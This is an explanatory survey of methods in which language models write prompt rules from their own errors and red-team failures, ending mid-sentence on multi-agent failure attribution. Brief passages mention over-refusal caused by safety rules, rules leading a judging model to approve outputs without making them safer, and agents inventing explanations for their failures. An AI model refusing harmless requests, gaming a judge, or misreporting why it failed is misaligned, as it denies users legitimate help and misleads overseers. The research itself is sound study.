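# How language models write new rules from their own errors and red-team failures

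## How a failure becomes a written rule

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. People steer it mostly with plain language in the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers, including standing instructions. When the model goes wrong, somebody usually edits those instructions by hand. In a growing group of methods, a model does this instead. It reads a batch of wrong or harmful outputs, states why they failed, and writes an instruction meant to prevent similar failures. Such an instruction is an induced rule, though many papers call it a principle or a guideline.

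In *From Errors to Rules*, Cui, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked a model to sort questions from the TREC dataset into six types by the kind of answer required. The model filed "What Japanese electronics company was named for a coastal city?" under "entities". The dataset's label was "human beings", because TREC counts companies, armies and bands as groups of people, a convention the label's name doesn't suggest. Shown the error, the model wrote that the classifier was treating companies as things rather than as human organizations, and it added a rule that questions beginning "What company", "What band" or "What team" belong under "human beings". The rule corrected the classification of more than 25 test questions that had not been used to write it.

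This failure is about as easy to turn into a rule as any. It came from a hidden convention that can be stated in one sentence and applies to many other questions. Most failures don't come from such a convention, or come from one that the model doesn't find.

### The loop

Most of these systems run a version of the same cycle. First, the target model, whose behaviour the rules should improve, works through cases where wrong outputs can be identified. ERGO, the method of Cui and colleagues, takes 20 labelled questions at a time. A rule writer, which may be the target model itself or another model, then reads the failures and writes or edits rules.

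The rule writer first produces a diagnosis, its explanation of why the output failed. ERGO instructs it to identify which pairs of labels the model confuses and why. *NLPG* (2026), which covers agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), instead instructs it to identify the decision that contributed to the failure and the part of the system responsible. The NLPG prompt then calls for one reusable instruction and forbids copying answers, names or dates from the failed task, because the easiest rule to write from a failure is one that just repeats its details.

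The system then checks each candidate. ERGO scores every candidate prompt on a separate validation set (102 questions for TREC) and keeps the best. *RIMRULE* (2026) drafts a rule for each failed run of a tool-using agent and adds it to a pool only if it passes the system's checks. The system puts accepted rules directly in the prompt or stores them in a rule library, from which it adds some or all of them to the prompt. The target model then applies the rules to new cases, and its new failures start the cycle again.

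Reflexion, an early system in which an agent writes reflections on its own mistakes, discards them when the episode ends, so the agent can repeat the same mistake in the next one. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) contrasts Reflexion with its own approach to argue for storing rules. Its coding agents load rules drawn from human reviewers' comments at the start of every later session.

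### Prompting and training

Few-shot examples and chain of thought also appear in nearly every experiment. Few-shot examples are solved cases, typically three to eight, placed in the prompt so that the model picks up a task without any change to the model itself. Chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. When a wrong answer includes this reasoning, the rule writer can object to a particular step.

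The other two change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on prompts paired with good responses, which makes similar responses more likely. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes the model more likely to respond like the better one. In one common form, a second model learns from the pairs to score responses, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) trains the first model to produce responses that score highly.

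### Constitutional AI

The practice of having models write safety rules from their failures builds on a method in which people wrote all the rules. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels marking which outputs were harmful. Their constitution, a list of rules for guiding or training a model, had 16 principles for criticising answers, and they wrote another 16 for comparing answers.

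In the first phase, the researchers took prompts from red teaming, which means testing a model with inputs meant to draw out harmful output, and gave them to a model that would help with anything. One prompt asked for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then asked it to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It replied that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they asked it to rewrite the answer to fix these problems, it advised against the hacking. The team repeated the critique and revision four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random each time, and fine-tuned a model on the revised answers.

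In the second phase, the fine-tuned model gave two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model picked the less harmful one according to a principle. Those choices, mixed with human judgements of helpfulness, were used to train the preference model for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers rated the resulting model more harmless than models trained on human feedback alone, and it was almost never evasive. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes using the list of principles in the same two phases to train the company's Claude models.

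Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles in an ad hoc way for research purposes. When training went on too long, the model became harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or padded its replies with lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers turned these failures into rules by hand, rewording principles to discourage overreaction. Behaviour seemed to improve, but they judged this by impression rather than with a test.

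When a list of rules comes from failures, its contents depend on which failures the testers or the dataset happened to turn up. This is useful because nobody writing rules for sorting questions would have thought to mention electronics companies. In *ITERALIGN*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024) describe a system that writes a constitution from red-team failures, and they argue that this also avoids the biases of whoever would otherwise have written the list. That seems too generous, because the biases move to the model that judges the outputs, the model that writes the rules, and the choice of red-team prompts.

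People can defend a handwritten principle by appealing to a value they hold, even before any model has followed it. But the only defence of a rule about "What company" questions is that it works, so whether to trust it depends entirely on how someone tested it.

### Four choices

The systems differ in where they get the failure signal, which marks an output as wrong. It may be a labelled answer, a score, a tool error, a reviewer's comment or another model's judgement. Labelled answers are the most reliable, but they exist only for tasks with a correct answer. There are no labelled answers for harm, so an automated safety system usually relies on a judging model. A rule can then lead the judge to approve more outputs without making them safer.

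A second choice is which model writes the rules. If a stronger model writes them, some of the gain may come from that model's knowledge rather than from the failures. Zhang, Madaan and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes*, used one model for every step of their main experiments to rule this out. In classification, at least, the writer's strength seems to matter less than one might expect. Cui and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 74.1% across eight datasets with a bare starting prompt, 82.4% with prompts it had refined itself, and 82.9% with prompts refined by the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The difference between the two refined scores is well within noise.

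The rule writer may also edit rules one at a time or rewrite the whole text. *RIMRULE* tries deleting or generalizing each rule in its library and keeps the edit only if a measure of total description length falls. ERGO rewrites the entire prompt every round, which can merge overlapping rules but can also drop a good one by accident. Forbidding deletion can make the prompt too long. *SAGE* (2026) instructs the rule writer to keep every existing rule intact but also to avoid bloat. On one task, FiNER, its prompt still grew to about 12,000 tokens (word pieces) of ever finer distinctions and transferred poorly to the test set, while two other search methods levelled off near 3,000. On another task, *SAGE* ended with the shortest prompts of the three. *ESPO* (2026) generates several candidate prompts from a single diagnosis, including one that merges redundant rules without adding length and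 one that softens or removes rules that fire too often.

The rules can stay in the prompt or be trained into the model's weights. In the prompt, anyone can read them and delete one, but they take up space in every query. Training them into the weights, so that the model behaves as if they were still in the prompt, is called internalization. Chen and colleagues do it by fine-tuning on answers revised under the new rules. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) uses worked examples instead of separate rules. After a verified failure, the model writes instruction-and-response examples of the procedure it missed, without seeing the correct answer, and these train an adapter, a small add-on to the weights. Internalized rules are harder to check one by one. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out that finding the effect of a single principle, or even of its wording, requires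 training several versions of the model.

### Observed failures and new cases

Whatever a system chooses on these four points, it faces the same gap between what it can measure and what its users want. Let $F$ be the set of observed failures, each consisting of an input $x_i$, the right answer $y_i$ and the model's wrong answer $\hat{y}_i$. Write $M(R,x)$ for the target model's output on input $x$ when it follows rules $R$, and let $s$ score that output as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. In its simplest form, the loop looks for the rules that do best on the failures it has seen:

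$$\hat{R} = \arg\max_R \; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F} s\big(M(R,x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The users care about the expected score on cases that have yet to arrive, drawn from some distribution $P$:

$$A(R) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\,s\big(M(R,x),\,y\big)\big]$$

$A(R)$ cannot be computed directly, but a held-out test estimates it by scoring the rules on cases not used to write or select them. Rules overfit when they improve results on the failures they were written from but not on new cases.

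Repairing a failure is weak evidence about $A(R)$, partly because rules of very different quality can repair the same failure. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a counting task. One rule tells the model to list each item in the input before giving the total. Another tells it to count tomatoes as vegetables, not fruits. If the failure involved a miscounted tomato, either rule might fix it, but only the first is likely to help with counting trombones.

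There is also a problem with $F$ itself: it contains no case that the model already got right, so it cannot register damage. Suppose the model is right on a share $a$ of cases without rules, and the rules repair a share $r$ of its failures but break a share $d$ of its successes. Then

$$A(R) - A(\varnothing) = (1-a)\,r - a\,d$$

where $\varnothing$ means no rules. Take 1,000 cases with 800 right at the start. A rule that repairs half of the 200 failures looks excellent on $F$. If it also breaks 15% of the successes, it gains 100 cases, loses 120, and leaves the model worse than before. Safety rules are exposed to exactly this. A rule written from harmful answers can cause over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and a set made up only of harmful answers has no harmless requests in it.

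Cui and colleagues guard against such damage by showing the rule writer correct answers along with the errors. They report that without the correct answers, it makes rules too broad and spoils cases the prompt already handled. Even so, ERGO averaged 85.6% over the eight datasets, the same as a prompt that just included 20 varied examples. The full method updates its examples and rules together, but a variant that updated only the examples did slightly better on average. So although the TREC rule is useful, writing rules may not have been the best use of those labelled questions.

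Fixing an answer doesn't confirm that the model correctly diagnosed what was wrong with it. Bai and colleagues found that their largest model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful. Large models did about as well when told to revise without criticising first. Chen and colleagues had a judging model check their revised answers, and it found no remaining failures. This mostly shows that a model can fix an answer it is looking at when told what is wrong with it. When a model's outputs vary from run to run, some failures also disappear on a second attempt without any rule.

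Small samples make all of this worse. *BayesPO* (2026) fits prompts by a guided random search rather than by reading errors, but it can also overfit to a few examples. On one task it tuned a prompt to six examples, and test accuracy fell from 81% to 49%, probably because the new prompt contained a length constraint that happened to suit those six. The method's own measure of fit improved more on this task than on the other five in that comparison. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compares two prompts for checking whether evidence supports a claim. Each got 16 of 24 development cases right, but on 120 held-out cases their accuracy differed by 8.34 points, or about ten cases.

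A held-out test only measures performance on data from the same source. Fu and colleagues stress that a prompt can keep performing well on unseen samples from the original dataset while getting worse on harder or slightly different versions of the task. Such changes are normal in red teaming, because attackers change their prompts once a rule blocks the old ones.

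## Learning reasoning principles from mistakes on a few examples

A prompt for a reasoning task usually contains a few solved examples, so the easiest way to collect failures is to hide the solutions and have the model attempt the examples itself. Zhang and colleagues did this in February 2024 with a method called LEAP (Learning Principles). It needs no labelled data beyond the three to six examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt, and one model does every step.

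### From wrong answers to principles

LEAP first has the model reason step by step through each example question zero-shot, meaning with no solved examples in the prompt. It samples 15 answers per question, with some randomness so that they differ. A program compares each final answer with the known one and keeps those that don't match. The model then receives each wrong answer with the correct reasoning and answer, explains the error, and writes down what to watch for in future. Zhang and colleagues instruct it to focus on the general principle rather than the single case.

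Each mistake yields one low-level principle. In a further step the model condenses these into high-level principles, which should make sense without any particular example in mind. Zhang and colleagues describe about five of them, but their prompt allows eight and every high-level list they print has eight. If $p$ is the ordinary prompt with its solved examples and $\mathcal{L}$ is one of the two lists, the new prompt is

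$$p' = \mathcal{L} \oplus p$$

where $\oplus$ means that the second text follows the first. Every test question gets this same prompt.

With three examples, LEAP takes about 34 calls to the model: three to sample the answers, about 30 to write a principle for each mistake, and one to condense the principles. Zhang and colleagues estimate that OPRO, an earlier method in which a model repeatedly rewrites an instruction based on how well it scores, takes between 1,500 and 27,000 calls. The estimate of 30 calls for writing principles holds if about two thirds of the 45 sampled answers are wrong. On a task the model mostly gets right, LEAP has far fewer mistakes to learn from.

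Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with logarithms. In one example, the model had to find $\log_{1/3} 9$. The answer is $-2$, because $(1/3)^{-2} = 9$, but the model dropped the minus sign and answered 2. From this mistake it wrote a principle about calculating powers of the base accurately, and added that a logarithm is the exponent that turns the base into the given number. The test question was $\log_{\sqrt{5}} 125\sqrt{5}$. With only the solved examples in its prompt, the model correctly rewrote $125\sqrt{5}$ as $5^{7/2}$ but then answered $7/2$, which is the exponent for base 5, not base $\sqrt{5}$. With the principle added, it calculated the exponent for base $\sqrt{5}$ and got 7.

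The principle doesn't mention the minus sign. The definition seems to be what helped, and the model could have written it without making a mistake first. Separate tests measure whether models can locate their own errors, but this example would work even if they couldn't.

### Gains on some models, losses on others

Zhang and colleagues tested LEAP on models from 2023 that have all since been replaced, so the scores are out of date, but the differences between conditions are still informative. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two tests of reasoning about text. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic over a passage. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and in this study the models had to answer them from memory.

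| Test | Model | Examples only | Plus low-level principles | Plus high-level principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | GPT-3.5-turbo | 63.20 | 63.35 | 63.00 |
| DROP | GPT-4 | 72.05 | 79.55 | 78.60 |
| DROP | GPT-4-turbo | 83.40 | 83.60 | 80.00 |
| DROP | Gemini Pro | 64.60 | 67.15 | 67.60 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5-turbo | 29.10 | 32.60 | 30.35 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4 | 36.35 | 39.30 | 39.65 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4-turbo | 38.10 | 37.85 | 38.75 |
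| HotpotQA | Gemini Pro | 28.25 | 23.70 | 25.50 |

The best result was GPT-4's on DROP, where it answered 150 more of 2,000 questions correctly with low-level principles. On the same questions, GPT-4-turbo answered 68 fewer correctly with high-level principles. Both changes are too large to attribute to chance in which questions were sampled. They may also depend on the particular list of principles used, because Zhang and colleagues generated only one for each model and benchmark. These scores therefore don't show how much the changes would differ with a second list, drawn from different wrong answers.

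Gemini Pro did worse on HotpotQA with either list. Zhang and colleagues judge its principles correct and useful, but wordy, repetitive and too closely tied to the examples they came from. For example, one is about comparing the start dates of two entities, and another is about classifying the work of mathematicians.

GPT-4's results count against this explanation. Its low-level principles for HotpotQA are at least as tied to their examples (one is about the inspirations for Matt Groening's characters in *The Simpsons*), yet it gained three points with them. It got the best result in the table, a 7.5-point gain on DROP, with principles that are no more general. Two of the four are about when the European Coal and Steel Community became the European Economic Community, a third is about touchdown passes, and the fourth is a reminder to give the final answer as a single number in the required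 format. Some of the gain may have come from that reminder alone, since a correct answer in the wrong format can count as an error.

The solved examples also raised scores more than the principles did. GPT-4 scored 27.80% on HotpotQA with neither, 31.20% with low-level principles only, 36.35% with examples only, and 39.30% with both. Gemini Pro depended much more on the examples. Without them, adding low-level principles lowered its score from 19.75% to 3.30%.

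The effects in mathematics were small. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, GPT-4 rose from 93.6% to 94.2% with low-level principles, or eight more problems solved, while Claude 2 fell from 84.3% to 82.7%. On MATH, which has harder competition problems, GPT-4 gained a percentage point and Gemini Pro lost 1.4.

The open model Llama-2-chat-70B got worse on both sets. On GSM8K, it scored 52.5% with examples only, 50.6% with low-level principles it wrote itself, and 47.0% with high-level ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave it low-level and high-level principles written by GPT-4 instead, it scored 49.8% and 51.0%. They conclude that the principles were fine and that the model failed to follow them. On some other tasks, it stopped answering and repeated the formatting instructions or made up new questions. Its accuracy on questions about dates fell from 81.2% to 0.27% with low-level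 principles.

### Thirty-seven wins out of forty-two

The broadest claim for LEAP comes from Big-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 short reasoning tasks. Zhang and colleagues report results for 14 of the tasks on three models, for a total of 42 task-model pairs. In 37 of these pairs, at least one of the two lists of principles beat the prompt that had only examples.

Giving a method two chances to win inflates this number. If the principles did nothing and each list had an even, independent chance of beating the baseline, at least one list would still win in three quarters of the pairs, which is 31 or 32 of the 42. Anyone using LEAP would also have to choose a list before seeing the test results. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in which kind of list worked better for which task. They recommend choosing with a validation set, which requires more labelled examples than the three LEAP is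 presented as needing.

A stricter count includes only pairs where both lists won. Zhang and colleagues report 24, but their own scores show only 18, plus five where one list won and the other tied. Chance would give 10 or 11 if the two lists were independent, but the second is a summary of the first. If they always won or lost together, chance would give 21.

Even so, 37 is more than chance would produce on either assumption. The selection of the 14 tasks is a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues picked those where the differences were "the most meaningful" and moved the other 13 to an appendix. In the appendix, at least one list beat the baseline in only 10 of 39 pairs, and both lost in 17. In six of the remaining pairs, the baseline already scored 100%, so no list could have won. Over all 27 tasks, at least one list won in 47 of 81 pairs. Chance would give about 61 if the lists were independent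 and about 40 if they always agreed. The results therefore don't clearly show any benefit on Big-Bench Hard as a whole.

Zhang and colleagues also count how many individual answers changed on each task. They don't name the model, but the baseline scores match those of GPT-3.5-turbo. Across the 27 tasks, the principles turned 303 wrong answers into right ones and 345 right answers into wrong ones. That is about 19% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones, but the model started with roughly three times as many right answers as wrong ones. Any extra text in the prompt would probably have caused some of these changes.

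A sensible principle can correct an answer even when the principles lower the overall score. In one task, the model has to classify errors in translations from German, one of which shortens "Potsdam" to "Pots". Without principles, the model called this dropped content. With a principle saying that any change to a name is a named-entity error, it gave the dataset's answer. This is a hidden convention, like the one about companies in TREC. Across the task, however, the principles fixed nine answers and introduced 16 new errors, and all three models scored lower with either list of principles than with neither.

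For 13 of the 27 tasks, GPT-4's high-level list contains only general advice on writing a good reply and nothing about the task. One task asks for the order of seven objects from a set of clues, and its principles recommend offering unique perspectives and keeping responses to a reasonable length. GPT-4's accuracy on this task still rose from 56.8% to 59.6%, so a score can move by 2.8 points even when the principles have no relevant content. In another list, GPT-4 repeated its instruction to write at most eight principles. It had probably made few or no mistakes on the three examples, so there was little or nothing to condense.

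When GPT-4 had real mistakes to work from, its high-level principles could be precise. One task describes a shape as a series of drawing commands and asks for its name. GPT-4 wrote that each line command adds a side, that the opening "move" command adds none, and that the starting point counts only once. Its accuracy rose from 54.4% to 58.8%. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote its own principles for the same task, and its accuracy fell from 67.33% to 60.13%.

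### Choosing principles for each question

LEAP gives every question the same list of principles, whether or not they apply. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieved In-Context Principles from Previous Mistakes*, tried to fix this by choosing different principles for each question. They also collected many more mistakes and had a stronger teacher model, GPT-4-Turbo, diagnose them and write the principles. The student models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen-Turbo, made the mistakes and used the principles.

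The student first works through a whole training set to produce a collection of mistakes. For GSM8K, the collection contained 1,622 mistakes by GPT-3.5-Turbo. For each mistake, the teacher writes a short reason, such as "Overlooking Details", and several more detailed insights into how to avoid it. A program converts the reasons into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and uses them to cluster the mistakes by cause. The teacher looks at a sample from each cluster and writes task-level principles, which are used for every question.

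When a new question arrives, the program searches each cluster for mistakes made on the most similar questions. Many of the insights from these mistakes repeat each other, so the program clusters the insights too and takes a few from each group. These become the question-level principles, which go into the student's prompt with the task-level ones. The teacher is not used after that.

LEAP's high-level principles are meant to apply to every question. Retrieved insights can be more specific because they appear only with similar questions. When Sun and colleagues replaced the retrieved insights with randomly chosen ones, accuracy fell, sometimes below that of the prompt without principles. This supports their view that irrelevant advice does harm.

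In one example, a pizza delivery costs $15 and the customer wants to tip a fifth of that. Asked for the total, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered $3, which is only the tip. With the retrieved principles, which included a reminder to check that all the components of a calculation were there, it answered $18. The task-level list included advice such as double-checking the arithmetic, which wasn't the problem.

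Sun and colleagues tested both student models on seven datasets with five ways of prompting, and adding principles raised the score in 67 of the 70 combinations. The gains were modest but far more consistent than LEAP's. GPT-3.5-Turbo's average rose from 61.13% to 63.60% when the prompt included ordinary solved examples, and from 55.34% to 59.62% when it had none. Sun and colleagues think the gain was smaller with examples because the examples already help the model avoid some of the same mistakes.

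All the principles for mathematics came from mistakes on GSM8K, but Sun and colleagues also used them on three other mathematics datasets. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 1.0 point on GSM8K and 4.21 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, so the principles evidently weren't tied to the questions they came from. But the smaller gain on GSM8K suggests that the particular mistakes may not have mattered much. GPT-4-Turbo may simply have been giving good general advice on word problems.

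Sun and colleagues removed each part of the pipeline in turn, but in every version GPT-4-Turbo wrote the insights after reading the mistakes. The experiment therefore can't rule out that it would have written equally useful insights without them. They also state that the teacher must be significantly more advanced than the student for the principles to be good. A larger collection of mistakes didn't clearly help. They varied its size from 500 to 3,000 on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, with Qwen-Turbo as the student. With solved examples in the prompt, accuracy stayed between 45.8% and 48.7%, compared with 47.96% in the main experiment without principles.

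### Mistakes without explanations

LEAP and its successor both turn a mistake into written advice before the target model uses it. The mistake could instead go into the prompt next to the right answer, without comment. Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce one version of this idea, called contrastive chain of thought, and found that it did no better than ordinary examples. They concluded that explicit principles were the key ingredient. However, the designers of contrastive chain of thought created its wrong answers by shuffling the numbers and equations in correct solutions, rather than using real mistakes.

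Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, used real ones. The peer-reviewed version of their paper carries the blunter title *No Need for Explanations*. They compared three prompts, each built from the same eight mathematics questions:

- the question and a correct worked answer, which is ordinary chain-of-thought prompting;
- the question, a wrong answer, an explanation of the error, and the correct answer;
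- the question, the wrong answer and the correct answer, with no explanation.

GPT-4 wrote the explanations. The researchers tested seven models on four mathematics datasets. The models solved new questions, corrected a given wrong answer, and judged whether an answer or a single step was right. The prompt without explanations beat the one with them in 88% of the combinations of model, dataset and task, and it beat ordinary chain of thought in 85%.

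The wrong answers made the third prompt longer than the first, and the extra length alone might have helped. Alazraki and colleagues therefore extended the ordinary prompt to 14 correct examples, which made it about as long. The prompt with eight pairs of wrong and right answers still did better in more than 80% of cases.

To check whether the models worked out the explanations for themselves, four annotators rated 300 explanations that models had written while judging answers. They scored each one from 0 to 2 without knowing which prompt had produced it. The average was 0.68 after ordinary examples, 0.98 after wrong and right answers, and 1.01 after wrong and right answers with explanations. Showing the models how to explain an error barely improved their own explanations.

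The advantage is smaller when models solve new questions, the task that matters most for LEAP. On average, the prompt without explanations beat ordinary chain of thought by 1.6 percentage points there and beat the prompt with explanations by 1.9. The gains were larger when the models judged or corrected answers, where a prompt full of wrong answers resembles the task. The strongest models gained little in solving new questions. WizardLM, the largest model of known size, scored 91.3% on GSM8K with ordinary examples and 91.5% with either of the other prompts.

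This tests LEAP only indirectly. Each explanation describes one error, while LEAP's principles are meant to apply to other questions too, and LEAP leaves the wrong answers out of the prompt. The mistakes in Alazraki and colleagues' prompts also came from older, weaker models rather than the ones they tested. But their result contradicts Zhang and colleagues' claim that the written principle is the key ingredient. Defending that claim would require showing that LEAP beats a prompt containing the same wrong answers without written principles.

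Showing corrected errors doesn't always help either. *Corrective In-Context Learning* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) reports that its version of few-shot prompting with corrections disrupted the models' understanding of the task and didn't refine their predictions. The benefit that Alazraki and colleagues found may therefore be specific to mathematics, where a reader can follow a worked solution to the step where it fails.

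### Learning from several attempts at once

The teacher's advice leaves open whether a model needs to make mistakes at all, since it could just write a list of tips for the task. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), by Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, compares the two approaches, using much stronger models than the 2024 work. Its main model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, both wrote and used the lessons.

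The method borrows its structure from GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. If a group of answers gets rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, GRPO gives answer $i$ the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

and changes the model's weights so that answers with a high advantage become more likely. The training-free version leaves the weights alone and replaces this number with a sentence. The model attempts a problem five times, and a program scores each attempt against the known answer. The model summarizes the attempts, states why some succeeded and others failed, and extracts a short lesson. If all five attempts were right or all were wrong, there is nothing to compare, and the method skips the problem. After each batch, the model edits its list of lessons by adding, deleting or rewriting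 entries, and the list goes into the prompt for the next round.

In LEAP, the model compares a wrong answer with a correct solution written by someone else. Here, it compares its own failed and successful attempts at the same problem, so it can already do whatever the successful attempts did differently.

The team ran three rounds on 100 mathematics problems and tested the result on the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. They averaged accuracy over 32 runs of each problem. In the tests where the model could run code, accuracy rose from 80.0% to 82.7% on the 2024 problems and from 67.9% to 73.3% on the 2025 problems. Each year's competition has 30 problems, so the larger gain is fewer than two problems. The model also made fewer tool calls as the list developed, which the team attributes to lessons about shortcuts and unnecessary calls.

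The controls are more informative than the headline scores:

| Lessons in the prompt | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 67.9 |
| Written without any attempts | 79.8 | 67.3 |
| One attempt per problem | 80.4 | 69.3 |
| Five attempts, correct answers unknown | 80.7 | 68.9 |
| Five attempts, correct answers known | 82.7 | 73.3 |

The same number of lessons, written without attempting any problems, gave no benefit, so the gain came from the attempts rather than from general advice, at least for this model and test. Using one attempt per problem, the condition closest to LEAP, helped only slightly. Comparing attempts without knowing which was correct also did little. Most of the gain required both comparing attempts and having a reliable failure signal.

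The team also emphasizes that learning the lessons cost about $18, while some methods that train a smaller model by reinforcement learning cost $10,000 or more and end with lower scores. This comparison mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the model, because DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus was far better than the smaller model to begin with. ReTool, one of the training methods, raised the AIME 2024 score of a model with 32 billion weights from 29.6% to 67.0%, while written lessons raised the score of a different model of the same size from 29.1% to 33.5%. Still, $18 is a good price for a few points on a model that is too expensive for anyone to train.

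The team also tried the method on web searching. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus scored 63.2% on WebWalkerQA, a set of questions that require browsing, and 67.8% with lessons from 100 training questions. On a small subset, DeepSeek gained 1.9 points, while a weaker model, QwQ-32B, fell from 27.5% to 25.5%. All the percentages for the subset fit a total of 51 questions, so the gain and the loss are probably one question each.

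## Can a model tell why it failed?

LEAP and its successors depend on a model explaining its own errors. To turn an error into a useful rule, the model must notice that its answer is wrong, locate the faulty step, name the cause, and write a rule that prevents the same error elsewhere. These are separate abilities, and a model can succeed at one step and fail at the next.

Suppose a shop takes 25% off a $40 shirt and then adds 10% tax. A model works out the price in four steps:

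1. 25% of $40 is $10.
2. $40 − $10 = $30.
3. 10% of $40 is $4.
4. $30 + $4 = $34.

The right answer is $33, because the tax applies to the reduced price. An answer key shows that $34 is wrong, but the model might still attribute the error to the subtraction in step 2. If it picks out step 3, it might label the error a multiplication slip, although 10% of 40 is 4, and write a rule about checking arithmetic. Even if it correctly identifies the error as taking a percentage of the wrong amount, it can write a bad rule. "Always apply a percentage to the latest total" fixes the shirt problem but gives the wrong answer for simple interest, where each year's interest is a percentage of the original deposit.

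### Noticing a wrong answer

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested how much models depend on an answer key. They had each model answer a question, review its answer and try again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, a program checked every answer and stopped the process once the answer was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

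| Model | Test | First answer | Two rounds, with key | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Without the answer key, every score fell because the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. With the key, they revised only their wrong answers and could keep guessing. GPT-3.5 fixed 57% of its errors this way on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, where two blind guesses among the remaining four would fix half.

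The losses also depended on the wording of the review prompt and on the model. When the prompt simply told the model to verify its answer, GPT-4-Turbo's score on GSM8K fell by half a point and Llama-2's fell by more than 20.

These models are long out of date, but *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a similar pattern. On HotpotQA questions of medium difficulty, reflection helped when most or all of a model's sampled answers were wrong and often did harm when half or more were right. This supports using known answers to select the failures before reflection starts, as LEAP and similar methods do.

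A model that has to check itself while it works may detect hardly any of its errors. *ReFlect* (2026) reports on a Qwen and a Llama model that had to reflect at fixed intervals. More than 90% of their reflections were stock statements that all was well, and reflecting changed an answer in one of 60 Qwen runs and none of the 60 Llama runs.

### Locating the faulty step

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) measured separately whether models can locate an error. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning that Google's PaLM 2 wrote on five tasks: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic and closing nested brackets. For the first four tasks, at least three people without special expertise marked the first wrong step in each piece. They agreed almost perfectly,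 so the errors were easy to see. A program did most of the marking for the brackets task.

Each model then had to name the first wrong step or say there was none. GPT-4 did best, at 52.87%, when it answered yes or no for one step at a time. GPT-4-Turbo reached 48.33%, and none of the other three models reached 25%.

More thorough checking didn't reliably help. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step before judging it, its score on shuffled objects rose from 65.33% to 90.67%, but its score on logical deduction fell from 67.67% to 10.33%. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every extra check gives the model another chance to report an error that isn't there.

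Tyen and colleagues then had PaLM 2 redo its reasoning from the true location of the error. This corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, while restarting from a random step corrected between 5% and 22%. They conclude that the bottleneck is finding mistakes rather than correcting them. But PaLM 2 didn't have to work out why the step was wrong, and it wasn't told that there was a mistake. A program removed the faulty step and sampled replacements until one differed. This can correct an answer, but it doesn't produce an explanation of the error that could be used to write a rule.

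*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) finds that models struggle to locate the error in a student's work even when they are given a reference solution. LEAP's rule writer has much the same task.

Sometimes a program can locate the failure for the model. *Honest Lying* (2026) studies agents like Reflexion, which can invent explanations for their failures when they reflect. It uses a parser to extract every action that got the reply "Nothing happens" and every action that the agent kept repeating. The model then gets a prompt to explain those failures without inventing its own interpretation. However, the parser can't catch a bad decision that the environment accepts without an error.

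### Failures in teams of agents

Locating an error is harder when several agents work together, because one agent's mistake may not cause trouble until much later, in another agent's work. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs. In 126 of them, a program had assembled a team of agents for the question. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents.

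The researchers call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and acting correctly from there on, would have turned the failure into a success. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected. The task is to find the earliest decisive mistake:

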